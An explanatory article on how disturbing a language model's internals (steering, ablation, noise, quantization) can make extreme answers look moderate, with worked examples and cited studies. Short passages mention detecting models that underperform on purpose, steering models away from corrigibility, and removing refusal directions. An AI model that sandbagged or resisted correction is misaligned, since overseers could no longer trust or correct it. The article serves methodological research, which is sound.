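# Regression toward neutral as an artifact in model intervention experiments

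## What is regression toward neutral in a model intervention experiment?

In a model intervention experiment, researchers deliberately change the internals of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and watch how its answers change. An answer that was extreme before the intervention, such as a flat "No" or a 6 on a six-point scale, sometimes becomes milder afterwards. This is regression toward neutral if the answer became milder only because the intervention disturbed the model, rather than because of what the intervention was about.

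A milder answer also has a more interesting possible explanation, which is that the extreme answer was a performance and the intervention exposed what lay behind it. Knowing roughly how a model arrives at an answer helps explain why the two explanations are easy to confuse.

### From a prompt to a probability

A language model cuts its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of (typically) several thousand numbers. That vector then passes through the model's layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time. Neither part replaces the vector. Both add to it, and Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the step as a plain sum:

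new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The residual stream is the running total at each token position. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a shared communication channel because every component reads from it and writes its result back. Anything a researcher adds at layer 10 is therefore available to every later layer.

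When the last layer has finished, the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by a large matrix, the unembedding, to get one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. For a token *i* with logit *z*ᵢ,

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If a question has two possible answers, a "Yes" logit of 5 and a "No" logit of 3 give a logit difference of 2, which softmax converts to an 88 percent probability of "Yes". A difference of zero gives each answer 50 percent.

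Entropy, *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, measures how spread out the probabilities are, in bits. A model certain of one answer has an entropy of zero. A 90/10 split has 0.47 bits, an even split between two answers has 1 bit, and an even spread over six ratings has about 2.6 bits. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses entropy to measure a model's confidence, with high entropy meaning low confidence.

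*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) calculates a model's rating as the average of the digits 1 to 6, each weighted by its probability, rather than using the single most likely digit. This is a finer measure, but an average of 4 can come from a model that puts nearly all its probability on 4 or from one that puts 60 percent on 6 and 40 percent on 1.

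### Four ways to intervene

Researchers can change a model's weights, the numbers that training fixed, or its activations, the numbers it computes afresh for each prompt. Steering changes activations. The researcher adds a vector to the residual stream,

*x*′ = *x* + α*v*

where *v* is the steering vector and α sets the strength and sign of the push. To get a vector for flattery, Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, takes many prompts with one flattering and one unflattering answer each and averages the differences between the activations that the two answers produce. Another way is to let an algorithm break the activations up into a large number of interpretable directions, or features. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) recalls one that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge; turning it up made the model talk about the bridge.

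One variant of steering, called clamping, holds a feature at a chosen value. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), interesting results typically required values outside the feature's observed range, perhaps because related features would normally be active alongside it. *Many Are My Names* (2026) accordingly calls steering an off-distribution intervention. The later layers receive an input unlike those in training, which is reason enough to expect side effects.

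Ablation takes something away. To ablate a direction *u* (a vector of length one), a researcher subtracts the part of the stream that lies along it:

*x*′ = *x* − (*x*·*u*)*u*

To remove a component, such as a neuron, a researcher has to replace its value with another. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) lists several candidates, including zero, the component's average over many prompts, and its value on another prompt picked at random. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses pairs of statements, one true and one false, to put every possible replacement value on a single scale. At +1 a neuron keeps its normal activation, at −1 it takes the value it would have on the opposite statement, and at 0 it is halfway between them, with no signal about truth either way. An activation of zero, or the neuron's average activation, falls at a point on this scale that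 depends on the data and differs for each prompt. So an ablation described as deletion may leave part of the signal in place, or overshoot and add some of the opposite signal.

Steering and ablation also test somewhat different things. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), if ablating a feature removes a behavior, the feature was probably necessary for it on those prompts, and if steering the feature produces the behavior, the feature was sufficient for it in that context.

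Random noise has no such target. The researcher draws a random number for each entry of an activation vector and adds it,

*x*′ = *x* + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

A noise level σ that barely affects one model can severely impair another. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) added noise to the activations of one sentence and asked easy comprehension questions in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*. Mistral-Small-24B stayed above 95 percent accuracy up to a σ of 0.004, and Seed-OSS-36B did so up to 0.27. Other researchers add the noise to the weights, for instance to look for models that underperform on purpose.

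Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, commonly 4 in place of 16. In its simplest form it rounds each weight *w* to the nearest multiple of a step size *s*:

*w*′ = *s* · round(*w*/*s*)

Quantizing a model rounds its values to a limited set of levels, only sixteen with four bits. People mostly do this to make models cheaper to run, but the rounding errors also disturb the model, and unlike noise, they stay the same from one run to the next.

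### What "neutral" can mean

The neutral point is the value that a model's answers drift toward when the model is disturbed. There are at least four candidates. One is even odds between two answers, which is a logit difference of zero. Another is the middle of a rating scale, such as 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 6. On a test with right and wrong answers, it can be chance accuracy, which is 50 percent with two options and 25 percent with four. It can also be the model's default output, which is what it tends to produce when the prompt gives it little information.

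A model can score at chance without giving the options even odds. If it answers "A" to every question with complete certainty, it will score 50 percent on a balanced two-option test. Chance accuracy also does not imply that the model is damaged. When Fornasiere and colleagues asked models which of two sentences had been perturbed, but had perturbed neither, accuracy was mostly at chance because there was nothing to find.

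A model's default output may not be indifferent between the possible answers. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) fed image and text classifiers inputs that looked less and less like their training data. The predictions tended to drift toward the best single guess that ignores the input. For a classifier, that guess is the frequency of each label in training. If nine in ten training examples were labeled "No", the predictions would drift toward 90 percent "No", which strongly favors one answer. Stolfo and colleagues describe something similar in language models, which fall back on the overall frequency of tokens in text when they are highly uncertain.

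Drift toward even odds and drift toward a default can happen in the same experiment. Kurtskhalia (2026), in *Quantization Amplifies Determinism, Not Bias*, compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Qwen3 models on requests for car recommendations. In the 8-billion-parameter model, quantization raised entropy at decision tokens by 0.091 bits, so single tokens became less predictable. But the chance that two samples would recommend the same brand rose by 5.1 percentage points. In the most striking case, the 16-bit model recommended Tesla in 13 of 20 samples and the 4-bit model in all 20. Most scenarios hardly changed, and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models showed no such narrowing, so this is not a general effect of quantization. Still, the example shows that "the answers became more neutral" is an incomplete statement without specifying which neutral point is meant.

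The same goes for ratings. Suppose a model's default answer on a six-point scale is 5. Drift toward that default would lower a 6 by one point, which looks like moderation, but it would also raise a 4, moving it away from the middle of the scale.

Answers can also cluster around the middle of a scale without any intervention. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) found this "central tendency" in models that scored clinical drawings from 0 to 5. Even with graded examples in the prompt, the models gave less than a 5 to nearly half of the drawings that deserved one.

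### The inference in question

In an invented example, a researcher asks a model how strongly it agrees that people should keep a promise even when nobody would notice if they broke it. The model rates its agreement 6 out of 6. The researcher then ablates a direction that seems to be associated with approval-seeking text, and the rating drops to 4. The researcher might naturally conclude that the 6 was performative, meaning that the model displayed a stronger view than its internal states support, and that 4 is closer to its real view.

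A model's answers may differ from what it represents internally. Wu and Shi looked for such a gap in Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, by having it rate the motives of a fictional physician who learns of a colleague's billing fraud. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property off the activations, and put the internal reading and the model's own rating on one scale, where 1 was the level of texts that state the motive outright. When the physician reported the fraud inside the clinic, the model's rating for duty was 1.18, compared with an internal reading of 0.69. The two readings did not reliably differ for intent to harm, where one might suspect that safety training had taught the model to withhold what it represents. Wu and Shi point out that a probe reads only one direction in the activations, so neither result settles what the model represents. But the evidence for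 a gap came from comparing two readings of the model without any intervention, so it did not depend on anything fading toward neutral.

A second explanation for the drop from 6 to 4 is that the intervention pushed the model toward the opposite view, so the 4 reflects what the researcher put in. Wu and Shi also steered the model away from duty and toward its opposite motive, intent to harm. The duty rating started 0.37 points above the human average, hardly changed until the steering reached 80 percent of full strength, and was 0.80 points below the average at full strength. That final rating is probably not the model's sincere opinion of the physician.

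An intervention can also target neutrality itself. When Anthropic turned up a feature labeled "Political neutrality and independence", the share of anti-abortion answers rose from 32 to 50 percent, which Anthropic interprets as neutrality on the issue. Given the label, the feature's content plausibly caused the shift, but merely disturbing the model could also have moved the share to 50 percent, and we can't tell which happened from this figure alone.

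The remaining explanation is disturbance. The intervention may simply have made the model worse at preferring one answer over another, without removing a mask or adding an opposing view. This loss of contrast, called flattening, can produce the 4 on its own. One part of the old, certain 6 mixed with four parts of an even spread over all six digits averages exactly 4.

But a disturbed model does not always regress toward neutral, so whether it did in a given experiment is an empirical question. When Wu and Shi tried random directions of the same length as one of their steering vectors, the model mostly stopped giving ratings, with only 3 to 5 percent of its probability left on the digits 1 to 6.

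*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) examines models from which the direction associated with refusing requests had been removed. On a decision task unrelated to refusal, the altered models became more optimistic, and their expressed confidence also shifted. The paper attributes these changes to "collateral damage" rather than the release of a stance the models had been holding back, because the original models had refused none of their 10,800 decisions and the confidence shift went in opposite directions in the two model families. The first reason is decent evidence against a stance hidden by refusals, though a model could slant its answers without ever refusing. The second is harder to interpret, because two models that start on opposite sides of a neutral point would also shift in opposite directions if both drifted toward it.

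The three explanations can also be true together. A steering vector can both carry an opposing view and disturb the model, and part of the original 6 may have been for show.

### A label, and its neighbors

"Regression toward neutral" is a description, not an established term. Much of the related vocabulary comes from a dispute over introspection, in which researchers inject a vector into a model and ask whether it notices anything. In that dispute, *Introspection or entropy?* describes "regression toward uncertainty" and compression, while *Introspection or confusion?* describes confusion and noise. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses a broader phrase, "generic perturbation effects", which covers anything that an arbitrary push of the same size would also do. *Latent Introspection* (2026) uses nearly the same words for an explanation that it rejects in its own case. Kang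 and colleagues use the phrase "reversion to the optimal constant solution", which refers specifically to the default output.

Regression toward neutral differs from two effects with similar names. A "yes-bias" would push every answer toward "Yes", including answers that were already "Yes", whereas flattening would pull those back. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested for a yes-bias and did not find one. "Regression toward the middle" in *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes differences in test scores between model versions, where items near the floor can only go up and items near the ceiling can only go down. It involves no intervention on a model's internals.

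## How can damage alone make an extreme answer look moderate?

An answer at the end of a scale can only move inward, so any disturbance that changes it will make it milder. How much milder depends on how the disturbance changes the probabilities. No real network exactly follows the first two models below, mixing and shrinkage, but they give a rough idea of how much softening to expect from a disturbance unrelated to the content of the answer.

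### Mixing in random answers

Suppose that a disturbed model gives its usual answer some of the time and picks at random otherwise. If *p* is the old probability of an answer, *u* is its probability under an even spread, and λ is the share of random picks, the new probability is

*p*′ = (1 − λ)*p* + λ*u*

Average ratings follow the same formula. An even spread over the digits 1 to 6 averages 3.5, so with λ = 0.3, an average rating of 5.6 falls to 0.7 × 5.6 + 0.3 × 3.5 = 4.97. A rating of 1.4 rises to 2.03, and a rating of 3.5 stays the same. Every rating loses 30 percent of its distance from the middle, so the most extreme ratings move the most. Random picks alone can therefore soften strong ratings while moderate ones hold steady, which someone might well misread as a sign that the strong ratings had been less sincere.

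The even spread is an assumption. If the random picks instead come from a default that averages 5, the 5.6 falls only to 5.42, while the 1.4 rises to 2.48. Agreement would then look more robust than disagreement, even though both underwent the same disturbance.

Psychologists have used the same arithmetic for people. *The Bayesian Sampler* describes a model by Costello and Watts in which people misremember a fixed share of past events, taking some successes for failures and some failures for successes. If 15 percent of memories flip, an event that happened 90 percent of the time will seem to have happened 78 percent of the time (0.85 × 90 + 0.15 × 10). Mixing with λ = 0.3 gives the same result for two options. In this model, the estimate is more moderate because the person's memory is noisy, not because they hold a milder opinion underneath.

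However, mixing with an even spread can't reverse a preference. If "Yes" was more likely than "No" before, it stays more likely for any λ below 1. This kind of mixing can't explain a rating that falls from 6 to 2, because the rating has crossed the middle of the scale.

### Shrinking the logit difference

The second model works on logits rather than probabilities. Suppose a disturbance multiplies every difference between logits by the same factor, say one half, perhaps because noise obscures part of the signal that separates the answers. Halving the differences is equivalent to doubling the "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's output more random as it is raised.

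For a question with two answers, the probability of "Yes" is 1/(1 + exp(−*d*)), where *d* is the logit difference. The table compares two disturbances, one that halves *d* and one that always adds 3 to it.

| Logit difference before | P(Yes) before | P(Yes) after halving | P(Yes) after adding 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.25% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| −2 | 12% | 27% | 73% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| +6 | 99.75% | 95% | 99.99% |

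Halving moves both "Yes" and "No" answers toward even odds, while adding 3 moves every answer toward "Yes". But the results are identical in the first row, so we can't tell from a single question with a firm "No" which one happened.

Shrinkage and mixing also have different effects when there are more than two answers. If a model puts 70 percent on a rating of 6, 20 percent on 5 and 10 percent on 4, its average rating is 5.6. Halving its logit differences lowers the average to about 5.3 and leaves the digits 1 to 3 at zero. Mixing with λ = 0.3 gives each of those digits 5 percent, so the model would sometimes strongly disagree with a statement it used to endorse.

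Shrinkage is arguably the less natural of the two logit models. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component adds to the residual stream, so it can easily change a logit difference by a fixed amount, but not easily by a fixed ratio. Removing a component that always contributes −3 would move a −6 to −3 and a −2 to +1, as in the last column of the table. They allow for exceptions, such as a component whose output depends on the logit difference so far. Disturbing many components at once could also have a different effect from removing one.

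In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) injected concept vectors into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and asked whether it had detected an injected thought. Without an injection, the logit difference was −3.96, or about a 2 percent chance of "Yes". A strong injection at the first layer raised it by 3.19, to −0.77, or about 32 percent. The same injections raised the logit difference by 3.22 on questions with nothing to detect, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, so the increase on the detection question doesn't by itself show self-awareness.

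Hahami and colleagues conclude that the injection biased the model toward "Yes" regardless of the question. That is plausible, but the model answered "No" to all of these questions without the injection, so a loss of contrast between the two answers would also have moved it toward "Yes". A disturbance doesn't always reduce contrast, though. Injections at layer 8 and later lowered the logit difference by 0.1 to 0.4 on average, which made the "No" slightly firmer.

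### The trap in comparing probabilities

Researchers often check an intervention by asking a control question that it shouldn't affect. If only the answer to the main question changes, the effect seems specific to that question. But this reasoning can fail when the control asks about something much less plausible than the main question does.

In the table, adding 3 to a logit difference of −2 raises the probability of "Yes" from 12 to 73 percent, while adding 3 to a difference of −6 raises it from 0.25 to 4.7 percent. With twenty samples of each, the first question would go from about two "Yes" answers to about fifteen, and the second, the control, from none to about one. The control looks almost unchanged even though the intervention shifted both logit differences by the same amount.

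*Introspection or entropy?* raises this objection to Anthropic's introspection experiments, which counted how often a model said "yes" to control questions. *Introspection or confusion?* gives an example from Mistral-Small (22 billion parameters). At a middling steering strength, the model answered "Yes" when asked if it detected an injected thought and "No" when asked if it believed that 1+1=3. This result is less clean than it looks, because the logit differences for both questions were rising in much the same way, and at higher strengths the model sometimes answered "Yes" to the 1+1=3 question too.

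The problem is worst near 0 and 100 percent. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) calculates that raising a token's probability from 99 to 99.9999 percent takes an extra 9.22 logits, though the probability changes by less than one percentage point. The usual remedy is to convert probabilities to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which for two answers equals the logit difference.

Converting probabilities to logits can also show that a control is weaker than it looks. In *Latent Introspection*, injecting a concept into an earlier part of a conversation raised the probability that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B would report an injection from 0.8 to 39.9 percent. Control questions with obvious answers moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. The rise on the main question is about 4.4 logits, and an equal push would also move a control by less than 0.2 points if the control started below about 0.0025 percent. So the obvious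 questions alone can't exclude a general push toward "Yes".

But the experiment also included ambiguous questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, which started near 50 percent. A push of 4.4 logits would have taken these to almost 99 percent, but they moved by at most 8 points. Proportional shrinkage fits no better. It would leave the ambiguous questions near 50 percent, but it would have to remove over 90 percent of the logit difference to produce the main result. That much shrinkage would have lifted a control from 0.0025 percent to nearly 30 percent. These calculations are rough because they treat averages over nine concepts as if they came from one question, but neither simple model accounts for the result.

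In the same experiment, answers to questions about common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points. In some conditions they shifted more than answers to the introspection question did, so the size of a shift depends on more than where the answer started.

Damage to a model can also move a logit difference toward zero. In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another and looks for a change in the answer. Suppose a model prefers the wrong answer on a corrupted prompt, so that the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one is −6. The researcher copies in an activation from a clean prompt and the difference rises to −3. The patch may have partly restored the right answer, or it may only have damaged the model and so weakened its preference for the wrong one. Of the five kinds of metric that Heimersheim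 and Nanda compare, they mark only the logit difference as definitely prone to this false positive. They still trust it most when metrics disagree, but recommend checking the individual logits or log-probabilities as well.

### Floors and ceilings

If a behavior appears in none or all of a model's runs, any change in its frequency must move it away from that extreme. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* includes an absurd question about whether a politician is injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Without steering, the model always said no. With steering, "yes" answers peaked at 12 to 16 percent. Any change had to be a rise in "yes" answers, whether steering pushed the model toward "yes" or just made its answers less reliable.

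Symmetric noise can move extreme ratings toward the middle when the scale has a limit. Suppose noise raises or lowers each rating by one point with equal probability, but ratings can't go above 6. Ratings of 3 become 2 or 4 and still average 3, while ratings of 6 become 5 or stay at 6 and average 5.5. Similarly, random answers would raise the score of a model that was deliberately performing below chance on a test.

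Ceilings can also make steering look much more powerful in one direction than the other. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) reports strong effects from steering models away from corrigibility, which is the willingness to let people correct or shut down an AI system, and smaller effects from steering toward it. The paper's explanation is that the models were already highly corrigible without steering, so they had less room to move in that direction. The difference therefore doesn't by itself show that their corrigibility was superficial.

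The same thing happens with ordinary changes to a prompt. When Wu and Shi added a sentence reminding the fictional physician of a professional duty, their internal reading of duty rose by 0.16, but the model's own rating rose by only 0.08. They attribute the rating's small rise to its already being near the top of the scale.

A behavior that never appears in the baseline runs may still have a nonzero rate. If it has a 5 percent chance of appearing in each run, it will be absent from twenty runs about 36 percent of the time. If it then appears after an intervention, the researcher may think the intervention produced it, when it would have shown up in a longer baseline.

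### Answers that leave the scale

The disturbed model may also stop giving valid answers and produce something else, such as a refusal, a stray word or gibberish. This failure can be hard to see if the researcher reads the rating from the probabilities of the digits.

The weighted average that Wu and Shi use as a rating, *R*, has a further step that matters here. They add up the probabilities of the six digits to get the digit mass, *M*, and divide by it:

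*M* = *p*(1) + *p*(2) + … + *p*(6)

*R* = [1·*p*(1) + 2·*p*(2) + … + 6·*p*(6)] / *M*

Dividing by *M* always produces a number between 1 and 6, even if *M* is tiny. Suppose a model starts with 90 percent of its probability on 6 and 10 percent on 5, for a rating of 5.9. If an intervention moves 96 percent of the probability to words that aren't ratings and spreads the other 4 percent evenly over the six digits, the rating becomes 3.5. A chart would show the model moving from strong agreement to the exact middle of the scale, even though it has almost stopped answering the question.

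Wu and Shi guard against this by excluding any rating with a digit mass below 0.20. The limit is fairly lenient, since a model with a mass of 0.25 would pass even though it would output something other than a rating three times out of four. But the limit made no difference to their main steering results, where the mass stayed at 1.00 at every strength, so the fall in the duty rating under steering was not an artifact of this kind.

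A model can answer outside the permitted scale even without an intervention. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. In one example, Qwen3-4B began by answering the multiple-choice question itself. It put nearly all its probability on the letter "A" and about five trillionths on the five permitted numbers combined, but the scoring method still computed a forecast from the probabilities of those five numbers.

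Across three Qwen3 models, such forecasts predicted which questions a reader would get right no better than chance, scoring 0.49 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Guo and colleagues began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the score rose to 0.62. So the models had a modest ability that their original forecasts had not shown.

Leftover probabilities can still be informative. In another test, Guo and colleagues compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" at a point where the same models were about to write something else. The two words typically held less than a ten-millionth of the probability, but their relative probabilities still predicted whether the model's trivia answers were correct, with a score of 0.86. This gives some support to *Introspection or confusion?*, which counts it as an advantage of the logit difference that it keeps its meaning when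 a model outputs garbage. A low probability mass is therefore a reason to check a measurement against something known before discarding it.

Some scoring rules add the neutral point to the data. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, includes one that mixes the model's answer probabilities with an even spread, weighted by 1 − α, where α is the total probability on valid options. If an intervention lowered α from 1 to 0.7, the rule would apply the mixture formula with λ = 0.3, regardless of whether the model's preferences had changed. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) substitutes an even spread when no valid survey answer has a usable probability. These rules are reasonable for handling missing answers in ordinary testing, but in an intervention experiment they would make a model that had stopped answering look as if it had become undecided.

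Researchers can avoid most of this by reporting the probability mass on valid answers before and after the intervention, and by reading some of the model's unrestricted replies. Guo and colleagues recommend both, and treat a median mass below one half as a warning sign.

### Regression to the mean, with no effect at all

Extreme behavior can also fade when the intervention does nothing. Francis Galton noticed in the nineteenth century that very tall parents tend to have children shorter than themselves, and very short parents tend to have taller ones. The same thing happens with any measurement that depends partly on luck. The highest scores include some that were high by chance, and those usually fall when measured again.

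Suppose a researcher has 1,000 prompts, each with a 50% chance of producing a certain behavior, and samples ten answers to each. The chance of seeing the behavior in at least nine of the ten answers is 11/1,024, so about 11 prompts will reach that level by luck, with an average of about 9.1 out of 10. The researcher selects these 11 as the clearest cases, applies an intervention and samples again. Even if the intervention has no effect, the new average will be about 5, so the behavior will seem to have nearly halved.

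This is an extreme case because the prompts don't differ at all. If half of them produced the behavior 90 percent of the time and the other half produced it 50 percent of the time, nearly all the selected prompts would come from the first group, and their average would fall only from about 9.5 to 8.9. The size of the drop depends on how much of the original variation was due to chance.

Medical researchers know this problem well, because patients tend to join trials when their symptoms are at their worst. Ostermann, Willich and Lüdtke (2008) warn in *Regression toward the mean* that in studies without a control group, people are likely to mistake the resulting improvement for an effect of treatment.

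Unlike mixing and shrinkage, regression to the mean doesn't make the whole set of answers more moderate. *A tutorial on the use of exploratory efficacy outcomes* gives the example of 50 hypothetical patients whose quality of life doesn't change between two measurements. Individual scores move because of measurement error, but the group's average and spread stay the same. Likewise, if we reran all 1,000 prompts, about 11 would again reach nine out of ten, though mostly different ones. Flattening wouldn't change that number here, because all of these prompts are already at even odds. But in the set where half the prompts produce the behavior 90 percent of the time, about 370 would reach nine out of ten on each run, and mixing with λ = 0.3 would cut that to about 165. A researcher who reruns only the selected prompts can't see whether the number across the whole set has changed.

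Selection can also exaggerate the effect of an intervention. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes a "winner's curse" in choosing prompts. When several prompts are equally good, the one that scores best on a limited sample will look better than it is. The same applies when a researcher tries fifty combinations of layer and steering strength and reports the one that weakened a behavior most.

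Some experiments are less affected by regression toward the mean. Wu and Shi calculate their ratings without sampling an answer, so rerunning the same prompt under the same conditions should give practically the same rating. But if a prompt was chosen for its extreme rating, that rating might be partly due to a quirk of wording, and a reworded version would then tend to score closer to average.

The remedy is to run the selected prompts again without the intervention. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends a health-program equivalent, looking at periods or groups with no program. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* suggests measuring patients several times before treatment, or giving each patient both the treatment and the control condition with a break in between. This is much easier with language models,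 because resetting the prompt and the internals removes all trace of the earlier run.

In the example with 1,000 prompts, the fresh run without the intervention would average about 5. If the run with the intervention also averaged 5, the intervention had no visible effect. If it averaged 3, the effect was a drop of 2 points, not the 6 suggested by comparing it with the original selection. Luck in choosing the prompts would not explain that drop, but mixing, shrinkage or answers that left the scale still could, because the fresh run has none of that damage.

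## Why would a disturbed network lose confidence?

Mixing and shrinkage describe how a disturbed network's answers could soften, but not why. Several known mechanisms could reduce its confidence, including a rescaling step at the end of the model and neurons that regulate confidence. However, networks also correct many small disturbances, and a large one can leave a model confident about something else. A disturbed model won't necessarily lose confidence, so researchers have to measure whether it did.

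### Rescaling at the last layer

Just before computing its logits, a language model rescales its final vector to a standard length. If an intervention has added something to the vector, the addition takes up part of that length and leaves less for the original signal.

Suppose the original vector is *x*, and the disturbance *e* is perpendicular to it and *r* times as long. By Pythagoras' theorem,

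length of (*x* + *e*) = √(1 + *r*²) · length of *x*

Rescaling shortens this longer vector back to the standard length, which multiplies the original signal by 1/√(1 + *r*²). Every logit difference shrinks by the same factor, as in the shrinkage model. For a logit difference of −6, the results are:

| *r* | Factor | Logit difference | P(Yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −6 | 0.25% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | −5.4 | 0.5% |
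| 1 | 0.71 | −4.2 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 0.45 | −2.7 | 6.4% |
| 5 | 0.20 | −1.2 | 24% |

The effect is fairly weak. A disturbance of the same length as the vector raises the chance of "Yes" only from 0.25 to 1.4 percent, and no disturbance of this kind, however large, can raise it above 50 percent.

The calculation assumes that the disturbance is perpendicular to *x*, that it doesn't favor "Yes" or "No", and that the layers in between leave both parts unchanged. A random direction roughly meets the first two conditions, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions its cosine similarity (a measure of alignment from −1 to 1) with any fixed direction is typically about 1/64. A steering vector often fails the second condition, since researchers usually choose it to favor one answer.

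The third condition is the most doubtful, because layers respond to their input. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, compared activations from real text with artificial ones in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. Real activations generally grew longer from layer to layer, while artificial ones with similar statistics shrank at many layers. So *r* may be very different at the last layer than where a researcher injects the disturbance. Even if the layers didn't respond to the disturbance, the normal growth of activations would dilute it. If the original part of the vector triples in length and the disturbance stays the same, an *r* of 1 falls to 1/3, and the logit difference shrinks by only 5 percent.

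### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some neurons work through this rescaling during a model's normal operation. The unembedding matrix maps a few directions in the residual stream to nearly zero, and Stolfo and colleagues found "entropy neurons" in the last layer that write almost entirely to those directions. These neurons make the vector longer without favoring any token, and the rescaling step then shrinks all the logits together.

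To test this, Stolfo and colleagues set neurons in GPT-2 Small to their average values and measured how much the model's prediction error changed, both with the rescaling free to respond and with it frozen. Freezing it made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed a large part of the effect of six entropy neurons. They found similar neurons in several other model families, including Llama 2 7B, as well as "token frequency neurons", which move the output toward or away from the overall frequency of tokens in text. A disturbance that acted through token frequency neurons would push answers toward a default rather than toward even odds.

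An intervention might lower a model's confidence by activating entropy neurons, though Stolfo and colleagues didn't test that. Damaging these neurons can raise confidence instead. When the researchers showed GPT-2 Small a passage of 100 tokens and then repeated it, the model became much more certain of the next token during the repetition, and one entropy neuron limited this increase. Capping the neuron at its average activation from the first pass cut the output's entropy by up to 70 percent. The neuron seems to act as a hedge, making correct predictions slightly worse but preventing very large errors when the model is confidently wrong. An ablation that happens to remove it would make the model's answers more extreme.

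The presence of entropy neurons also can't account for every difference in confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, a 2025 comparison of base models and the chat models made from them, found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with very similar weights, although the two kinds of model differ in confidence. The same neurons could still activate differently in the two.

### Inputs unlike the training data

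A disturbed activation is an unfamiliar input to later layers, so it might make a network's output drift toward the best constant guess. Kang and colleagues saw this drift when they gave networks unfamiliar data. They used eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews, and measured how unfamiliar the test data were by how well a separate classifier could tell them from the training data.

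One explanation for the drift is that unfamiliar inputs produce a signal that weakens from layer to layer. A trained layer responds mostly to the limited set of directions that its training inputs use, and unfamiliar inputs overlap less with those directions. As the signal weakens, the constants that each layer adds come to dominate the output. In small image networks, these constants alone produced something close to the best single guess for all inputs. Adding layer normalization, a rescaling step, didn't change the pattern.

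The results are less informative about language models. The only text model Kang and colleagues tested was DistilBERT, a small classifier, and they kept only the unfamiliar reviews that it misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less certain about examples they get wrong, so this selection could have produced some of the drift. Kang and colleagues also changed the networks' inputs rather than their internals.

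They found exceptions among images too. A model that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted toward the default when they blurred the faces, but moved away from it when they added speckled noise. The noise raised its age estimates, perhaps because the model had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A disturbance that resembles evidence for a particular answer pushes the model toward that answer.

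*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) extends the idea to language models. When researchers fine-tuned models on example answers, the models' predictions on unfamiliar questions drifted toward the mix of answers paired with unfamiliar questions in the fine-tuning data. When the researchers trained with rewards instead, one reward scheme led the models to guess randomly on these questions and another led them to abstain. The neutral point therefore depends on training. A disturbed chatbot that starts to hedge may do so because its training rewarded hedging on strange inputs, rather than because it had doubts all along.

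*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) describes a possible link between unfamiliar inputs and lost confidence. Chat models internally represent surprise, meaning how low a probability the model had assigned to the latest token. Steering this representation toward high surprise raised the entropy of the output, and steering it toward low surprise reduced the entropy. The models also represented entropy, but steering that representation had only a marginal effect.

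They also compared five chat models on each other's replies, and every model had its lowest entropy when it read its own. An intervention that makes a model write things it would not normally write might therefore make it less certain as the reply goes on. This is a guess, since their measure concerns surprising tokens, not altered activations. This effect also couldn't explain a softer rating when the rating is the first token the model writes.

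### Probability that leaks to other words

Ordinary steering can also make a model less certain while it moves probability from one answer to another. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, a sentence ending in "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Likely next words included "maintain" and "operate". They added a probe direction for third-person verbs to make the model predict "maintains" and "operates" instead. At intermediate strengths, much of the probability went to "to", which is neither form of the verb.

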